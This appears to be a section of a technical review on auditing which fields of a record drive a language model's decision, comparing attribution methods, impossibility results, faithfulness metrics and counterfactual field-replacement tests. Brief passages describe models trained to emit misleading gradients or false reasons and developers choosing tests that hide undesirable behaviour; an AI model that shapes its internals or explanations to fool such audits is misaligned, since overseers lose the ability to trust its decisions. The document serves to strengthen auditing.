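The sum on the left measures the record's direct effect on the answer with each text held fixed, and the sum on the right measures how the record changes which text the model writes. An ordinary field score covers only the direct effect, and only for the one text the model produced. To check how much this leaves out, the auditor can also score the reasoning tokens. If their total is much larger than the total for the fields, the ranking of fields may describe only a small part of the decision.

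Several methods trace influence back through the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes one called CAGE. It scores every generated sentence or token against everything before it, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

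Suppose 0.9 of the influence on an answer comes from a reasoning sentence and 0.1 comes directly from price, while 0.8 of the influence on that sentence comes from condition and 0.2 from price. Price then has a direct score of 0.1, and condition has a direct score of 0. If we also count the influence that passes through the sentence, condition scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and price scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

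The paper tests CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, using four Llama and Qwen models. It measures the share of relevant sentences that get roughly equal credit. CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but most of the gain came from methods that replace or delete text. With integrated gradients, the average gain was about 4%, and the result was slightly worse on two of the four models. CAGE did better in all 40 tests that deleted the highest-ranked sentences of these problems, including those with integrated gradients. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the sums stable but hides any field that made the answer less likely.

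*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the scores. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words under study, with the same written response in both runs. It measures the difference in the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, and uses a modified backward pass to divide this difference among the replaced tokens. At each operation, the pass uses the slope of the line between the two runs' values instead of the slope at one of them, so the token scores add up to the measured difference.

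This table compares the method with AttnLRP and FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B. FlashTrace is an earlier method that follows importance back through the response in repeated steps. The table shows the percentage of the known evidence that each method found within a fixed share of the input. For HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it shows how often each method found all of the supporting facts.

| Task | Share of input | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
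|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two values for one key | 10% | 25.4 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| Find the values of eight keys | 10% | 7.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 10–30% | 79.0 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| HotpotQA, all supporting facts | 30% | 87.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |

DeltaTrace usually did best, and its 2-point deficit on HotpotQA is a single example out of 48. With eight keys, however, even its score was close to the 10% that a random ranking would find. It also had the best results on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that replaced the highest-ranked tokens with an end-of-sequence marker, but DeltaTrace uses the same marker as its reference, so the test probably favours it.

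A high field score can reflect the field's effect on the wording of the response rather than on the decision. If a model begins by restating the listing, removing "black" makes the words "a black BMW" in its reasoning much less likely, so colour gets a high score even if it plays no part in the answer. In the formula above, if every possible text leads to a yes, the sum on the right is the gradient of probabilities that always add up to 1, which is zero. The fields still affect the wording, and DeltaTrace includes that effect in their scores. Sampling several texts for the same record and checking which lead to a yes would separate the two effects, but would take more compute.

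Other recent methods have similar aims. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, also adds up direct and indirect paths, and gives extra weight to tokens that pass on a lot of influence from earlier tokens. *Tokengeist* (2026) repeats the tracing step across the turns of a conversation and works with several existing attribution methods.

Some studies examine the reasoning steps instead of the input. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how parts of a reasoning text affect later parts, without access to the model's internals. Its scores predicted the effects of removing parts better than the alternatives did across five datasets and four models. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences, typically ones that make a plan or go back on an earlier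 step, have an outsized effect on what follows. A field could therefore matter mainly because it changed one such sentence.

Neither CAGE nor DeltaTrace was tested on a planted rule over named fields. *Pando* can't provide the missing evidence, because its models give their reasons after the answer, too late to affect the decision. Its results for gradients and RelP therefore apply only to models that answer straight away.

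### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The proof covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on its own function when the output is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

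The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one feature moves within a set distance of its present value. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan, and an auditor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Take any two possible behaviours, A and B, and a test that chooses between them using only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct choice among models with behaviour A, and sensitivity the lowest among models with behaviour B. Then

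specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model does equally well.

An integrated gradients score does not show whether raising an input from its present value would increase or lower the output. For a model f with one input z, a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1, integrated gradients give z the score f(1) − f(0). The score is 1 if f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and it is also 1 if f rises from 0 to 2 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at z = 1. Raising z from 1 increases the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second.

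The proof assumes that the feature can take values outside the distance in question and that the baseline gives some weight to those values. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that show either behaviour nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks satisfy. The result is about the worst model in that set, so it doesn't show that the methods fail on a typical one. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

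Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, but meeting these requirements doesn't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Plain gradient norms fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result that favours gradients. For small enough changes in a feature, a gradient can perfectly separate models whose output responds to the feature from models whose output hardly does. As stated, this result seems to need a limit on how sharply the models' outputs can curve. A curve such as Kα², where α is the change in the feature, has zero slope at α = 0 but can rise arbitrarily far within any fixed distance if K is large enough. If no model's second derivative exceeds M, the result holds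 for changes up to ε/(2M), where ε is the response per unit of change that counts as real.

This is only limited reassurance about field scores, because replacing "used" with "new" may not be a small enough change. RelP norms aren't complete either, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they also lack the guarantee for small changes because RelP replaces the real slopes. Signed relevances add up to Δ under the right conditions. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover them either, because they depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself, but the requirement that they add up to Δ could mislead users in the same way.

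Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five data tables and three sets of images. For each, they trained ten networks and tested whether the scores showed the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tables but were no better than guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, so local slopes reveal more about them. A language model reading a car listing is a very large network, but its input has fields like a table's, and these experiments don't show which matters more for how well gradients work.

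### Models trained to mislead

Deliberate manipulation can make gradients highlight irrelevant tokens while hardly changing a model's predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe this weakness as well documented for attribution methods in general.

A developer who expects a gradient audit could train the model to produce misleading gradients. The misleading models in *Pando* don't test this, because their training rewarded only false reasons. For a model from an untrusted source, a low score is therefore weak evidence that a field doesn't matter until someone has changed the field and checked whether the answer changes.

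## Checking the ranking by changing the fields

The direct way to find out whether a field matters is to change its value, leave the rest of the record alone and run the model again. For the used BMW, the auditor replaces "used" with "new". If the answer goes from yes to no, condition mattered for that car, whatever its field score was. Doing this with many records and values gives each field a *flip rate*:

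flip rate = replacements that change the answer ÷ replacements tried

The auditor should also record Δ, because a replacement can have a large effect, such as cutting the margin from 5 to 0.5, without changing the answer. Unlike gradient norms, the results show the direction of a field's effect. For example, a list of prices with the model's answers shows whether it picks cheaper cars and roughly at what price its answer changes.

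### How many replacements to make

Zhong and colleagues used a large version of this test to decide which fields count as relevant in *Pando*, with 10,000 new values per field and a flip rate of 1% as the cut-off. Chance has little effect on the measured rate with that many draws, since a field with a true flip rate of 1% would change the decision about 100 times, give or take 10.

The other nine values matter more, and Zhong and colleagues don't say whether these came from one listing or many. Suppose colour affects the answer only for cars with eight or nine seats. If every draw starts from the same five-seater, colour's flip rate is zero, but if each starts from a new random listing, the rate can be as high as 12.5%, because a quarter of the cars have enough seats and the new colour differs from the old one half the time.

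The test measures the trained model's behavior, including its mistakes. If a model follows its rule 97% of the time, changing a field that the rule ignores could, in the worst case, change the model's answer in about 6% of the draws. That field would pass the 1% cut-off. This is the right result for an auditor, because the model does respond to the field.

A smaller test is usually enough. Suppose an auditor tries five alternative values for each of ten fields in ten listings. That takes 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 forward passes, plus ten for the original answers. Computing field scores for the same listings takes ten forward and ten backward passes. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on a short prompt, the replacements would take about 35 seconds and the field scores about one second. The car listings need only 300 replacements, because five of the fields have just one alternative value.

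Testing many listings is better than testing many values per listing. If 50 independent replacements of a field never change the decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that the field's flip rate is below about 6%. But five replacements in the same listing aren't independent when the field matters only for certain cars. With five replacements in each of ten listings, the auditor can rule out only exceptions that cover more than about 26% of cars. Fifty listings with one replacement per field take nearly the same computing time and let the auditor rule out exceptions above about 6%, provided each replacement is large enough to reveal the effect.

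For a numeric field, the replacement values should include both ends of its range. Raising the BMW's price from $37,259 to $38,000 would miss a cut-off at $40,000, and five random prices between $5,000 and $100,000 would miss a cut-off at $95,000 about three times in four.

When comparing flip rates across fields, the auditor also needs to consider how the new values are chosen. Switching the colour always changes the answer if a model decides by colour alone, but a random new price changes it only half the time if the model decides by price alone, with a cut-off at the median. If the auditor draws the colour at random too, it often stays the same, and both fields have a flip rate of 50%.

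### When gradients are still useful

With ten short fields, replacing their values gives a direct answer in half a minute of computing, so there is little reason to rely on scores. Gradients become more useful as records grow. A medical record with 1,000 entries would need 50,000 replacements under the same plan, and each run would take longer because of the added text. The field scores would still need only ten forward and ten backward passes.

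An auditor can then use the scores to choose which fields to test first. For example, replacing the 50 highest-scoring fields and a random 100 of the other 950 takes 7,500 runs. The random sample can reveal a bad ranking. If none of those 100 fields matters, a 95% confidence bound still allows for more than two dozen that matter among the remaining 850.

Gradients also help when an auditor isn't allowed to run the model on new inputs. Zhong and colleagues imposed this restriction by giving every method the same ten random listings. Without it, an auditor could have repeated the replacement test and reproduced the benchmark's own list of relevant fields. The restriction makes sense for measuring what a method can extract from a fixed set of runs, but it is unusual in practice, because anyone who can run a backward pass can normally run an altered record too. The opposite is more common, since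 many commercial models accept queries but don't provide gradients, which leaves replacement as the only option.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a value

An auditor can also remove a value or hide it behind a placeholder. These changes answer different questions:

| Change | What the model reads | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "in new condition" | The effect of the car being new instead of used |
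| Mask | "in [unknown] condition" | The effect of withholding the condition |
| Delete | "in condition" | The effect of taking the word out of the text |

Deleting a field avoids having to choose a replacement value, and it suits records that people often leave incomplete. But the models in *Pando* saw all ten values in every training example, and a rule such as "yes if the car is used" doesn't cover a car with no condition listed. The model will still output yes or no, and its answer may depend on how it handles malformed text. In that case, a large change in Δ would not be evidence about the model's rule.

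A tutorial for Captum shows the same problem with the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". By default, the software deletes each part in turn, and without "Dave" the sentence has no subject. Replacing the parts with plausible alternatives, such as "Sarah", "Seattle" and "doctor", avoids this, but the result then depends on which alternatives are used. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The tutorial therefore averages the effects over several alternatives.

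It also changes linked values together, so that Palm Coast, FL becomes Seattle, WA rather than Seattle, FL. A loan record has similar links, for example between monthly and annual income. Changing both incomes keeps the record consistent but doesn't show which figure the model uses. Changing only one could show that, but the resulting contradiction might affect the decision instead.

Some evidence suggests that natural replacements matter less than this reasoning implies. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, report that filling masked words with suitable alternatives from a BERT model gave no measurable benefit over a fixed substitute such as an empty string. They worked mainly with news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, where the text around a missing word still carries much of the meaning. A record with a fixed set of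 fields has less surrounding context, so natural replacements still seem safer there.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn that a developer could choose changes that hide undesirable behaviour. They suggest that a separate party choose the changes and be allowed many queries. A developer who tested only small price changes, for example, could truthfully report that none of them affected the answer.

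### Fields that back each other up

Changing one field at a time fails when either of two fields is enough for the answer, as with the rule that accepts any car that is used or costs less than $40,000. The auditor can find such cases by changing two fields at once. Ten fields make 45 pairs, so with one alternative value per field, ten listings take 450 runs. With five alternative values per field, each pair has 25 combinations and the total rises to 11,250 runs.

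A test that needs fewer runs keeps one field and replaces all the others with values from a record that got the opposite answer. Suppose the model rejects a new car at $60,000. In each run, the auditor replaces one value in that listing with the corresponding value from the used BMW at $37,259. Under this rule, either "used" or the low price is enough on its own to produce a yes, but no other value is. The auditor therefore finds both sufficient reasons in ten runs. If the rule required both conditions, neither value would be enough alone.

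*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, combine many such tests into one number per field. The calculation starts from the alternative record and switches the fields to their real values one by one. A field's Shapley value is the average change in Δ when that field is switched, taken over all possible orders. Suppose Δ is −5.0 when neither price nor condition has been switched, 4.6 when either one has, and 5.0 when both have. Switching the condition to "used" adds 9.6 if it happens before the price is switched and 0.4 if it happens after, so its Shapley value is 5.0. Replacing only the condition in the original listing would change Δ by just 0.4.

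Like integrated gradients, Shapley values can be the same for a rule that requires both conditions, so auditors should keep the individual results as well as the averages.

Exact Shapley values for ten fields require running the model on every combination of real and alternative values, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs per listing. Sampling 100 random orders takes about 900 runs, so it saves little. With twenty fields, the exact calculation takes more than a million runs, and 100 random orders take about 1,900.

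### Two methods built for language models

*TabSHAP* uses a version of this idea and deletes whole fields at a time. For each combination of remaining fields, it compares the model's class probabilities with those for the full record, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With natural logarithms, the similarity is

similarity = 1 − divergence / ln 2

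which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. A field's raw score is the average similarity over the combinations that include it, minus the average over those that don't. The method tries up to 800 combinations per record, including every one that leaves out a single field. This only approximates Shapley values, because a true Shapley value gives different weights to combinations of different sizes.

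The final step of *TabSHAP* can mislead because it subtracts the lowest raw score from all the scores and scales the results to add up to 1. Raw scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so one field appears to dominate even though none had much effect. The divergence also has no sign, so the scores don't show which class a field supports.

The tests used one model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict high incomes from census data and heart disease from clinical records. Deleting the top-ranked fields lowered the model's confidence faster than deleting fields at random or in order of their importance to XGBoost, a different kind of classifier. These are weak comparisons, since there is no reason to expect another model's ranking to fit this one. *TabSHAP* wasn't compared with gradients or with simply deleting one field at a time. The language model's overall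 ranking had a correlation of about 0.65 with XGBoost's, and it gave more weight to fields with descriptive text, such as occupation and education.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for long documents. It scores large units such as sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. For example, in a document with 20 paragraphs of ten sentences each, testing the paragraphs and then the sentences of the top three takes 50 runs, compared with 200 for testing every sentence. However, a paragraph whose sentences have opposite effects could score low and never be split.

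MExGen can use any of three scoring methods. Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time. C-LIME repeatedly deletes a few units at once and fits a linear model to the results. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using only combinations of nearby units. In all three, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these with PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley method, on summaries of news articles (XSUM and CNN/DM) and answers to questions (SQuAD). They deleted the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. A higher number means a better ranking, but the scale differs between models.

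| Data and model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
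| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

Leave-one-out always scored at least 89% as high as the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP. This is useful for auditors with a limited budget, though a test that deletes text tends to favour methods that also delete text.

The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of a document by their importance to the summary. Granite-3.3-8B's own rankings scored about half as well as MExGen's when MExGen had access to the output probabilities. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the gap was small, and on CNN/DM its own ranking tied with leave-one-out at 13.5.

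### Measuring whether a ranking is faithful

Researchers often judge a whole ranking with two measures that DeYoung and others introduced in 2020. If p is the probability of the model's original answer, then

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top-ranked parts)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(top-ranked parts alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the rule with two sufficient reasons, a ranking that puts condition first would do well on sufficiency, because "used" alone is enough for a yes. It would do badly on comprehensiveness until the top-ranked parts also included price.

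Both measures depend on how much text the test removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a popular variant doesn't control for this. In that variant, each word's score, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the test keeps the word's embedding rather than setting it to zero. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more words.

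On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT kept between 18 and 21. (DeepLIFT is a backward pass that compares the input with a reference.) Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this variant), and the four gradient methods got between 0.086 and 0.089. The random ranking appeared more faithful because the model received more of the review.

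Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers the expected share from 50% to 36% without changing their order. With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested. But they still beat three of the eight other methods on comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the rankings were poor or the task needed more context.

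The same bias could affect field scores. Gradient norms tend to favour long fields, and deleting the top three fields removes more text if they include price than if they are colour, brand and condition. Replacing values instead of deleting them largely avoids this.

### Equally faithful methods that disagree

Rankings can do equally well on a faithfulness test and still point to different causes. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. He used plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain each choice, then altered the inputs of the customer with the highest score. With plain gradients, the alteration changed the choice in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the network. The averages for the three methods were within 0.02 of each other.

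The methods ranked the kinds of information differently. For the networks with a standard attention design, plain gradients gave about 60% of the total score to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave the most to a group that includes the running state of the route.

Afifi concludes that equally faithful methods can give different explanations. But his test altered customers, while the disagreement was about types of information. Two methods could select the same customer based on different types of information and get the same result. Altering only the time windows, or only the demands, would have tested the disputed claim. To confirm a ranking of fields in a language model's prompt, a test likewise has to replace fields, rather than delete high-scoring tokens anywhere in the prompt.

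These networks aren't language models, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over. Afifi also compared explanations across four separately trained copies of each network, and the explanations matched on the top customer only about half the time. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after a developer retrains a model, even if its overall performance stays the same.

### Two control checks

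A ranking should change when the model's trained weights are replaced with random ones, because the model no longer contains what it learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others ran this test on image classifiers and found that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels still produced much the same picture, so those pictures couldn't have been explaining what the networks had learned.

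Afifi applied a related check to the route planners. In the attention-based networks, altering the top customer changed the choice in 47% of steps with trained weights and 27% with random weights. In one of the other designs, the figures were 49% and 12%. He takes the attention networks' smaller gap as a sign that part of their scores comes from their architecture. That is possible, but the random networks' preferences were very weak, so small disturbances could change their choices. Comparing the two rankings directly would give clearer evidence.

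For field scores, the auditor would recompute the ranking with random weights, or with the model from before fine-tuning. Price has five digits and may well score high even with random weights. If it tops both rankings, its score isn't good evidence that the trained model uses price.

The other check is a dummy field, such as a random stock number, which shows how high an irrelevant field can score. The auditor first replaces the number many times to check that the answer doesn't change. If it does, the model is using a meaningless code, which is worth reporting. One dummy could score low by luck, so it helps to try several in similar positions. A real field that was no different from 19 dummies would have only a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring them all.

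### An order of work

An auditor with access to the weights could proceed as follows:

1. Collect records with both answers, including unusual cases, and set aside those where Δ is close to zero.
2. Compute the field scores and write down the ranking before testing it.
3. Replace every field, one at a time, with plausible values across its whole range. If there are too many fields, test the highest-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.
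4. Where no single replacement changes a confident answer, keep one field and replace the others, or replace pairs.
5. Repeat the scoring with a dummy field and with an untrained or earlier version of the model.
6. Report the flip rates as the main result, with the values tried and the number of records.

Any of these results should stop the auditor from trusting the ranking:

- Replacing the top field rarely changes the answer or Δ, even together with other fields, while replacing a low-ranked field often does.
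- A dummy field scores about as high as the fields at the top.
- The ranking is nearly the same with random weights.
- The order of the top fields depends on whether the auditor adds up or averages the token scores, and the replacements don't support either order.
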